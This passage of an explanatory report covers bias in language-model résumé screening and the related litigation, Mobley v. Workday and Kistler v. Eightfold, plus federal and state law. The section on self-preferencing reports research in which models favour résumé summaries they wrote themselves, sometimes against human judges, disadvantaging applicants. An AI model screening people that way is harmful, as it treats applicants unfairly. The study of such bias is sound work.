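The most reliable fix in their study changes the model's internal calculations. The researchers ran the model on texts about different groups and averaged its internal numbers for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race or sex. While the model screened résumés, they set its internal numbers to the midpoint along that direction, so the signal no longer varied between candidates. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college test, although the directions came from other material. One of the four models lost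 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, and the others lost about one point or less.

This requires access to the model's internals, and Karvonen and Marks applied it only to open models. A vendor that runs its own copy of an open model could use it, but a recruiter with a subscription to a chat service could not.

### Models that prefer their own writing

A model can also favour applicants for the way they prepared their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chat models became common. They had several models write new opening summaries and left the rest of each résumé unchanged. They then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one.

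The larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjustment for measurable features of writing quality. A gap of 82 points means that a model picks its own summary 91% of the time. Three of the models still tended to pick their own summary when human judges thought the other was better. In simulated hiring rounds, candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

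Telling the models to ignore who wrote the résumé reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 61 and one Llama model's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced them more, to 30 and 23, but this gives two of the three votes to models that Xu and colleagues don't regard as typical hiring tools.

Using a chat model isn't a protected trait, so a rejected applicant would have to show that the screening model's preference for its own writing disproportionately harms a protected group. Xu and colleagues raise unequal access to AI as a risk but don't measure it. Suppose 20% of applicants with human-written summaries make the shortlist and 32% of those who used the employer's model do, the largest advantage in the simulations. If 70% of men used that model, the impact ratio for women would fall below 0.8 only if fewer than 23% of women had used it. A difference that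 large seems unlikely.

An age discrimination claim may be stronger, if older applicants use chat models less. New York's audit doesn't measure outcomes by age, so it would not reveal the disparity. An applicant who had those figures would be in a better position, because the employer would have to defend a preference that has little to do with the job.

### What a yearly audit would show

Most of the gaps in these experiments would fail the four-fifths test only if the employer were selective. A gap fails when the lower selection rate is less than 80% of the higher one, which happens when the higher rate is less than five times the gap. The 5.8-point advantage for women that Gao and colleagues found in one model would fail if the model approved fewer than 29% of women. The 12-point gap in Karvonen and Marks would fail if the favoured group's selection rate were below 60%. Bertrand and Mullainathan's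 gap was only 3.2 points, but employers called back so few applicants that the ratio of the two callback rates was about 0.67.

If a recruiter picks 40 people from 100 men and 100 women, a gap of about four and a half percentage points between the two selection rates would push their ratio below 0.8. That gap is only four or five people, which chance could easily produce, so an auditor would need many more applicants to distinguish bias from chance.

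A model can also score better on an audit because it discriminates. Suppose a model that ignored sex would select 30% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 0.80, because the men in this pool had more of the experience it selects for. If the model also favours women and selects 27% of them, the ratio rises to 0.90, but the model is now treating applicants differently because of their sex. American law protects White and male applicants too, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that claimants from majority groups do not face a higher standard. However, disparate treatment usually requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent a model's output would prove.

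A group's overall selection rate can hide the effect of names on individual applicants, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, changing the name changed one small Llama model's answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The net advantage for Black names was only 3 points, because in about 1,460 of those pairs the White name got through and the Black name did not. Some of these reversals may be random variation, but where the name was the cause, it lost the applicant an interview.

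*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million short summaries that four models wrote of matched résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. The factual sentences stayed largely the same, but the final sentence, which assessed the candidate's fit, varied more. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation changed some outcomes without consistently harming any one group. An audit of those decisions could therefore find an impact ratio close to 1. An auditor would have to rerun individual résumés under other names to detect the effect.

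New York's audit would also miss the penalty for disability, because it does not count disability, and the lower salary estimates for women, because those are not selections. Employment discrimination law covers both disability and pay.

Testing with matched résumés could reveal more, but only if the test uses the employer's own prompt. The models Karvonen and Marks tested would have shown almost no bias if they had been given only the bare prompt.

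### How close name swaps come to real hiring

Name swaps give strong evidence that a model responds to a signal of identity, but weaker evidence about which trait it responds to, because a name can also suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating the traits, but few résumés do so, and a model may respond differently to a label than to a name.

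Most of the experiments also use candidates who are equally qualified on paper. In a real pool, applicants differ, and a small preference matters only to those near the cut-off. Gao and colleagues showed their models one candidate at a time and Wang and colleagues showed two, while the recruiter pasted in 200 at once. Nobody can infer how many women would appear in a list of 40 from a gap in single judgments. None of these experiments followed an applicant through to an interview and a job offer.

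The experiments are not fully independent, because Wilson and Caliskan, Xu and colleagues, and Keita and colleagues all used the same public collection of 2,484 résumés from one résumé-building website. Many of the models are also out of date. In Gao and colleagues' study, only GPT-3.5 clearly favored White names, and an employer hiring today is unlikely to use it.

A published experiment is therefore weak evidence against a particular employer. A test of the employer's own prompt and model would be stronger evidence, but a rejected applicant can't run one without the employer's records. If the employer bought the tool, the vendor may be the only one with the prompt.

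## Mobley v. Workday: discrimination law and the company that supplies the tool

A rejected applicant who suspects that software was to blame can sue the employer that used it, but in February 2023 Derek Mobley sued the supplier, Workday, in the federal court for northern California. Workday's recruiting platform had handled his applications to many different companies. Judge Rita Lin has since ruled several times on which claims may go ahead, but not on whether they are true. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools put any group of applicants at a disadvantage.

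### From the first complaint to the agent ruling

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and been rejected every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

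Mobley accused Workday of discriminating by race, age and disability. Judge Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, then filed a brief supporting him. The agency argued that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent, a theory that the law firm Seyfarth calls novel.

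The federal statutes prohibit discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Notice of Questions*, Lin (2024) asked the lawyers before the hearing whether Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools take an active part in decisions or only that they automate criteria that employers have already set. Her ruling that July depended on this distinction (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation, because Workday's website advertised software that could move candidates forward or reject them automatically, and rejection emails sent in the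 middle of the night suggested that no person had been involved.

Workday argued that the word "agent" in the statutes makes only employers liable for what their agents do, not the agents themselves. Lin replied that Workday had raised this too late and that the wording of the statutes contradicted it. She also refused to treat software differently from people. In 1982, an appeals court had held a benefits administrator liable as an employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher retirement payments than women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

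The judge had tested the point at the hearing with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers who use it knowing. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be accused of intentional discrimination. So unless the vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

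Mobley lost on two other points. Lin held that Workday is not an employment agency, because such agencies "procure employees", meaning they find people for jobs, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. This part of the ruling could matter for agents built on language models, because a company whose main business is an agent that searches professional profiles and invites people to apply is much closer to finding employees than Workday was with its screening tools.

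Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under binding precedent, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. He may bring these claims back if he finds evidence of intent in Workday's documents. Until then, the federal case rests only on disparate impact.

### Fifteen thousand applicants

Claims under the federal age discrimination act can proceed as a collective action, which covers only people who choose to join. In February 2025 Mobley asked to notify everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been denied an "employment recommendation" (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). Workday told the court that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the collective might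 have hundreds of millions of members (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

Lin granted preliminary certification on 16 May 2025. Workday had objected that it does not recommend candidates, that employers decide whether to turn on the AI features, and that applicants differ too much to sue together. She answered that the plaintiffs were challenging one policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people, and that they all alleged the same injury, losing the chance to compete on equal terms. On the size of the group, HR Dive quotes her as writing that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

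The decision proves less than the size of the collective suggests. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, courts grant preliminary certification almost routinely because plaintiffs need only substantial allegations, and they examine the case more closely after both sides have exchanged evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people screened by HiredScore, a separate product that Workday had acquired. Workday objected that the two products use different algorithms, but she left that objection for the later stage.

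Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs. More than 15,000 applicants joined.

### Age, California and gaps in a career

The day before that deadline, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination act. Workday had argued that only employees can bring such claims. It noted that Congress had considered extending the act to applicants but had not done so, and that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had rejected applicants' claims. Lin instead followed a 2017 decision of her own court (HR Dive, 2026). She was also persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the act protects applicants, though courts no longer have to defer to agencies on unclear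 statutes.

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the lawyer Bussing summed up the ruling as "not much, carry on", since it left the case roughly where it had been. That is fair for most of the ruling but understates the importance of the age question. Two appeals courts are on Workday's side, and the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, could eventually join them and end the age claims of all 15,000 people. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question early because doing so would not move the case forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

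By then Mobley had three co-plaintiffs, and they had added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday objected that California law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. Lin disagreed on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools at its California headquarters and that the screening starts there. If so, the misconduct happened in California wherever the applicant was. She also held that Workday can be liable under the state act for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs.

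This could affect language models more than it affects Workday. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California. A court that treated one of them as an employer's agent could apply California law to applicants in states with weaker laws.

The June ruling also let a disability discrimination claim continue. Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, had lost her claim in March because she had not explained how a screening tool could detect either condition. Bussing doubted that a tool could. The revised complaint named medical leave, interruptions in employment, and patterns that look like treatment and recovery as proxies, meaning information that stands in for an unstated trait. Workday argued that the new allegations went beyond what Lin had allowed the plaintiffs to add, and she held that they did not. Maatman and colleagues show that this decision was narrower than the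 refusal to dismiss described in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. Lin did not find that Workday's tools penalise gaps in employment, or that a gap is a reliable sign of illness.

A language model could plausibly use such a proxy without anyone intending it. The résumé lists the dates of every job and may include a line explaining that the applicant spent a year in treatment.

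### Workday's defence and the March hearing

Workday denies all the claims. It says that its tools assess only qualifications, that its customers control their own hiring, and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm they don't harm protected groups. The statement about qualifications is relevant to intentional discrimination but does not answer a disparate impact claim, which concerns neutral criteria with unequal effects. The test results could answer that claim, but Law360 reports that in June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot see it.

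On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action as well. Unlike the age collective, a class can include people who have never heard of the case. According to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), which relays Reuters in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so the tools learn to prefer similar applicants. Workday disputes this.

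Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the class, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) explains that breaking up the collective would leave its members to sue individually. Lin will hear both filings on 9 March 2027.

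The filings give the clearest public description of the technology, and they describe matching tools rather than chat models. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention. Workday says that two companies built them, that the features learned from different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

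Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. The expert did not analyse age either, because the data Workday and its customers handed over don't include it, which is a serious gap in an age discrimination case. The plaintiffs might estimate ages from graduation years, but they would then have to defend the estimates.

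Workday's argument that the features made no difference is weaker. It relies on the plaintiffs' declarations, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But because most applications fail everywhere, one would expect those outcomes at both sets of employers even if the features were biased. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received about 27 million offers, or fewer than eight for every 100 applications. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the features were on than where they were off.

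According to Law360, Lin said in January 2026 that the evidence suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". This is a problem for the plaintiffs because a court can refuse to certify a class if its lawyers cannot represent it properly.

### The steps of a disparate impact claim

To make a disparate impact claim under Title VII, a claimant must identify a specific employment practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good alternative that does less harm.

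Mobley's complaint met the requirement to identify a specific practice by naming the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. Workday objected that the tools vary with each customer's preferences, but Lin found it plausible that they share a common component that discriminates. The practice is harder to identify when a recruiter pastes 200 résumés into a chat model. It could be the model, the prompt, or the recruiter's habit of inviting everyone the model names. A provision Congress added to Title VII in 1991 suits this problem. It allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. The provision doesn't apply to the age discrimination act, so an applicant claiming age discrimination has to identify the practice more precisely than one claiming sex or race discrimination.

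If ten recruiters at one company each write their own prompt, the employer will argue that it has ten separate practices. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), when it held that 1.5 million women could not sue together over decisions that local managers had made at their own discretion. The claimants' best answer is that the model is the common component because all ten prompts go to it. They would have to show that it favors the same groups under different prompts, and the experiments on résumé screening suggest that it often doesn't.

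Claimants need statistics to show a disparity. The recruiter's first list, with 25 of the 100 men and 15 of the 100 women, fails the four-fifths test, but the gap is only about 1.8 standard deviations, and courts usually look for two or more before they rule out chance. If the employer gets the same result from a second vacancy with 200 applicants, the combined gap is 2.5 standard deviations and the claim becomes much stronger. But the claimant can combine the vacancies only if the recruiter used the same practice for both, and the employer will cite every change in the prompt as evidence that it did not.

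The claimant must also show that the practice caused the gap. Mobley relied on more than 100 rejections, their timing, and research on biased software. That was enough at the complaint stage but would not be at trial. A language model allows better evidence of causation than most hiring practices, because an expert with the employer's or vendor's records can repeat the screening with the names swapped, whereas a manager's interview can't be repeated that way.

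The employer's defence is the hardest part of the law to apply to a language model. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 describe how an employer can show that a selection method is valid, for example by checking whether people who score well go on to do the job well. An employer can run such a study on a test with a fixed scoring key, but a recruiter who asks a model for "the best 40" has not defined what it should measure, and a study of one prompt provides little evidence about the next. The employer could argue that the model selected for relevant experience, but would need evidence beyond the model's own explanation.

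Age claims are easier to defend. The employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimant cannot win by proposing a better alternative. But an employer that cannot say which factor its model relied on will have trouble showing that the factor was reasonable.

The question of alternatives favours the claimant under Title VII because a prompt is easy to change. Replacing a written examination takes months, but telling a model to ignore career gaps takes one sentence. The claimant's expert can measure the effect in an afternoon. The claimant still has to show that the model finds equally good candidates with the new prompt, but if it does, the employer has little excuse for refusing to use that prompt.

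### Who the agent is when nobody sold a hiring tool

In 2024, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set a limit on agent liability. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and then removed everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet has no role in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections would not be an agent either.

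A company that sells a screening product built on a language model falls on Workday's side of this line, because it writes the prompt and offers the product for ranking applicants, and its customers delegate that task to it. The maker of a general chat model is harder to classify. The model's role for the recruiter is much closer to Workday's alleged role than to a spreadsheet's. The recruiter gave the model no criterion except "best", so it did more than carry out the employer's instructions. Lin emphasised the function an employer delegates rather than how the agent performs it, and the recruiter delegated nearly all of the screening.

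But in ordinary agency law, an agent agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. The maker of a chat model has not agreed to screen anyone's applicants, doesn't know that the recruiter is using the model that way, and may even have forbidden it. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Workday, by contrast, advertised its tools for the purpose that Mobley complains about. A court deciding today would probably hold that the chat model's maker is not an agent. A developer that promoted its model to recruiters, or sold a ready-made screening assistant, would have a weaker defence.

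Only the employer would then be liable. The recruiter would not be personally liable, because the Ninth Circuit held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not agents in this sense. Applicants would still have a remedy, but a less practical one. Mobley could sue a single company over rejections by a hundred employers. If a hundred recruiters used the same chat model to reject applicants, those applicants would have to find out that each recruiter had used it and sue each employer separately, often over too few applicants to establish a disparity.

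It also brings back the gap Lin described with her hypothetical about Black colleges. In her example, the vendor at least knew what its tool did. If a chat model has learned a preference from its training text, the developer and the employer may both be unaware of it, in which case neither intended to discriminate. Disparate impact may then be the only claim an applicant has.

### The federal retreat

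The federal government has been moving away from disparate impact since early 2025. That January, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI from its website. The main document, from May 2023, had explained how to apply the four-fifths rule to software and warned employers that they could be responsible for a tool even if a vendor had designed it. The guidance was never binding, so removing it didn't change the law, but employers lost the clearest statement of how the agency interpreted it.

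On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to give such cases low priority and told the Attorney General and the EEOC to review those already under way. In September 2025 the EEOC instructed its staff to close the remaining complaints that relied on disparate impact. The federal credit rules for lenders no longer include disparate impact either.

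Applicants can still sue over disparate impact because the president cannot repeal a statute. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under Title VII in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote it into the act in 1991. Applicants must first complain to the EEOC, but they can sue even if it refuses to act. Mobley complained in 2021, and the agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, which left him free to go to court.

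The retreat still weakens private claims. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while a private applicant must first know enough to write a plausible complaint. Mobley could cite an unusual number of rejections, including one emailed at 1:50 a.m. An applicant rejected once by a recruiter using a chat model has no such evidence. The agency's views also influence courts. In March, Lin gave weight to the EEOC's view that the age act protects applicants, and if the agency abandoned that view, Workday could cite the change on appeal.

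### Whether the law should keep disparate impact

Supporters of the order argue that groups' outcomes differ for many reasons, but disparate impact law treats the difference as a sign of wrongdoing. They say employers who fear a lawsuit then hire by race or sex to make their numbers look right, which is also discrimination and, according to the order, unconstitutional when the government compels it. Fear of a lawsuit led New Haven to discard the results of a firefighter promotion exam, because White candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city expected a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who passed, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

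Language models make this temptation greater because a recruiter who sees 15 women on a list of 40 can keep rerunning the prompt until the list has 20. Telling the model to ignore career gaps is probably lawful because it changes a neutral criterion, but telling it to choose more women is disparate treatment. Discarding one list after another because of who is on it looks much like what New Haven did.

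Defenders of disparate impact reply that a disparity alone does not win a case, because the claimant must trace it to a practice and the employer can justify the practice. They also argue that intent is too hard to prove. Duke Power had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When that became illegal, it required a diploma or test scores for the better jobs, although White employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs well. The Supreme Court did not need to decide what the company had intended, because the requirements kept Black workers out and the company had not shown that they were related to the work.

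The defenders of disparate impact have the better argument about language models. An employer that sets an exam knows what is on it and can be questioned about its reasons, but one that uses a chat model may have no reasons beyond the model's answer. Without disparate impact, that employer would have little legal incentive to find out whom the model leaves out, and would be safer not knowing. Courts can address the legitimate worry about quotas by punishing employers that select by race or sex, as *Ricci* already allows.

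### California and Illinois

States have moved in the other direction. California's Civil Rights Council adopted employment rules on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover software that makes or helps make hiring decisions, so a person's involvement does not exempt a chat model. Spreadsheets and word processors are exempt unless they make the decision. The rules define an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf, directly or indirectly, to carry out a function the employer traditionally exercises, including screening by software. This definition is close to Lin's reasoning in 2024, but it does not settle whether a developer that never meant to act on the employer's behalf is an agent.

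Employers in California must keep data from automated-decision systems for four years. A recruiter's prompts and the model's answers plausibly count as such data, which would give a claimant much of what an expert needs to rerun the screening. The rules also make it relevant to a claim whether the employer tested for bias. An employer that has tested its prompt therefore has a reason to disclose the results. If it keeps them privileged, as Workday has, it may struggle to rely on them in its defence.

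Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. Employers there may not use AI in recruitment or hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, so a claimant does not have to prove intent. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these purposes. The amendment's definition of AI includes generative AI, so employers cannot argue, as they can in New York, that the law does not cover chat models. The amendment particularly helps older applicants, because the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, does not allow applicants to bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination act.

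The Illinois act also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An employer that pastes whole résumés into a chat model would be wise to remove the addresses first. Unlike California's rules, the Illinois amendment is aimed at employers rather than their vendors. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

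The federal government may challenge these laws. In December 2025 Trump signed another executive order, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state or federal statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that federal law or the Constitution already overrides the state laws. That would be difficult for the older parts of the Illinois and California acts, which prohibit discrimination by any method and don't mention AI.

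## Kistler v. Eightfold: is an AI-written score a consumer report?

Two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are suing the hiring-software vendor Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They argue that the scores Eightfold gives applicants are consumer reports, so Eightfold must follow the same rules as a credit bureau or a background-check company. Their theory requires no evidence of bias, whereas Derek Mobley has to show that Workday's hiring tools put a protected group at a disadvantage.

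### What the act requires

Suppose the recruiter with 200 applications orders a background check on every applicant. The employer must first tell each applicant, in a document that contains nothing else, that it may obtain a consumer report, and it must get the applicant's written authorisation. It must also certify to the reporting agency that it has done so, that it will follow the rules on rejections, and that it won't use the report to discriminate unlawfully. The agency may not supply a report for hiring without this certification.

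An employer that plans to reject someone even partly because of a report must first send that person a copy and a summary of their rights. It must then wait a reasonable time before rejecting them and send a second notice when it does, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff have suggested waiting five business days. The recruiter would have to send 160 copies, wait a week and send 160 more notices. The act counts any employment decision that harms an applicant as adverse, so the employer would owe these notices even if the recruiter never opened the 160 files.

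The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" and leave out most negative information that is more than seven years old. People can ask to see their file and its sources. If they dispute something in the file, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. For a wilful violation, a person can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a court can add punitive damages.

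### Two applicants and a score out of five

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through a link that included Eightfold's name. Bhaumik, a project manager, applied to Microsoft, which sent her an automated rejection two days after one of her applications. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the complaint by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, alleges neither woman got an interview, a notice about a consumer report or a copy of anything Eightfold had produced about her. Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, is one of their lawyers.

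Eightfold's Match Score runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, and employers can use it to rank applicants. The plaintiffs base their account of how it works on a post by one of Eightfold's engineers. A language model first converts the job description and the applicant's profile into lists of numbers called embeddings. The system uses these to identify jobs that may involve similar work, such as machine learning engineer at a fintech company and data scientist at an insurer. Software then compares skills and seniority, predicts the applicant's future job titles, and measures how closely the applicant resembles people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features into a prediction.

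The plaintiffs sometimes call the whole system a proprietary language model, but by their own account the language model does only the first of three steps, and no chat model writes the score.

The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold adds information the applicant never sent. As they describe it, Eightfold's privacy policy says that the platform takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, and that the company may infer people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. But a privacy policy can cover more than a company did with any one application. The claim that Eightfold gathered the two women's location data, social media profiles and device activity rests only on "information and belief", which means that their lawyers expect to find the evidence later.

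The federal claim is mainly that Eightfold supplied reports without obtaining the employers' certifications. The plaintiffs have seen neither report, so they do not identify a false statement in either. They also sue under California's unfair competition law and its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975, which has rules similar to the federal ones. The 1975 act sets minimum damages of $10,000 per person, but not in class actions, so the federal minimum of $100 per person for wilful violations matters more here. For a class of a million people, that minimum would come to $100 million if the violations were wilful.

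### Eightfold's answer

Eightfold moved the case from state court to the federal court for northern California on 2 March 2026, according to AI CERTs. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives the new case number as 3:26-cv-1768. In April the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act does not cover software that analyses, for employers' internal use, information people provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July reply, Eightfold denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports, and called the act a lasting solution to "a different problem", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

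Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments on 4 August. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) was published around the start of September. Her ruling on this motion will decide whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. A judge at this stage generally has to accept the plaintiffs' plausible allegations as true, so Eightfold's denial that it uses outside data can't help it much yet.

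### Testing the definitions

The act defines a consumer reporting agency as a person that, for a fee, regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers to provide consumer reports to third parties. A consumer report is a communication by such an agency that bears on someone's credit or on their "character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living". It must also be used, or expected to be used, as a factor in a decision such as hiring.

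The Match Score probably bears on personal characteristics. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for treating a tool's output as a consumer report gets stronger as the tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to inferring a candidate's qualities. Akin Gump reports that Eightfold allegedly labels applicants with terms like "team player" and "introvert", which are inferences of this kind. Eightfold has said that the score describes the match between a candidate and a job, and is not a stand-alone score for the candidate, but a prediction that someone will do badly in a job is information about that person. Sticking to facts doesn't necessarily keep a vendor outside the act either, since companies that only confirm people's employment dates also produce consumer reports.

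It is harder to say who does the evaluating. In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (Polenberg, 2026), a lawyer who represents businesses argues that the employer does, because AI software produces nothing until somebody activates it. This is a poor way to distinguish Eightfold from a credit bureau, which also produces a report only when a lender asks for one. Polenberg's better argument is about control. He would ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who decided what data went in and how to interpret the result.

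A precedent that binds Judge Gonzalez Rogers supports that argument. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the Ninth Circuit considered software that Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages, licensed to lenders. The software had wrongly treated a couple's earlier short sale as a foreclosure. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a reporting agency, because the lenders who used the software assembled and evaluated the information. It added that Fannie Mae's purpose was to help lenders determine which loans it would buy, not to supply consumer reports.

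Eightfold can argue that, like Fannie Mae, it only licenses a tool. The plaintiffs' best reply is that Fannie Mae's lenders entered credit reports they had obtained themselves, whereas Eightfold allegedly supplies some of the data as well as the software. In addition, employers pay Eightfold to assess applicants, while Fannie Mae's goal was to buy loans.

The third-party requirement raises the same dispute. PayPal and Eightfold are separate companies, so a score that Eightfold calculates and shows to PayPal looks like something one company furnishes to another. Eightfold answers that its software is part of PayPal's own hiring system, so PayPal is looking at its own output. This would be convincing if Eightfold kept each customer's records apart and used them only for that customer. But the plaintiffs infer from the privacy policy that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it when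 the same person applies elsewhere. If they can prove this, Eightfold looks much more like a bureau with a file on each person. However, its advertising mentions only "aggregated, anonymized" data, which could mean that past applications train the model without any named person's record passing from one employer to another.

The act also excludes reports that contain only information about "transactions or experiences between the consumer and the person making the report". This exclusion lets a bank tell another lender that a customer missed payments to the bank, without making the bank a reporting agency. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) identifies the exclusion as a possible issue in the case.

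In *Sweet v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the exclusion to a hiring tool. LinkedIn sold a search that listed people who had worked at the same companies as a candidate, so that an employer could ask them for references. The court dismissed the claim partly because the information came from LinkedIn's own dealings with its members, who had given it their job histories to publish. The court also found that the lists helped employers find references and did not measure anyone's suitability.

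Eightfold could argue that an applicant who uploads a résumé through its page is dealing with Eightfold in the same way. But Kistler sent hers to apply to PayPal, and it describes her experiences with earlier employers, not with Eightfold. The Match Score does measure suitability. The exclusion also covers only reports limited to the applicant's own dealings with Eightfold, so a single fact from GitHub would make it unavailable. Eightfold has a better chance with *Zabriskie*.

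### The withdrawn circular

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the act, issued a circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores of workers. It supported the plaintiffs' reading of "assembling or evaluating". According to the passages Outten & Golden and Towards Justice quote, a company could meet that definition if it collected consumer data "in order to train an algorithm" that scores workers for employers, or if it generated scores with data from anyone other than the employer receiving them, including the company's other customers and public sources.

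The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw. Epstein Becker Green points out that the withdrawal does not change the statute. The circular was never binding, so the plaintiffs can still make the bureau's argument themselves.

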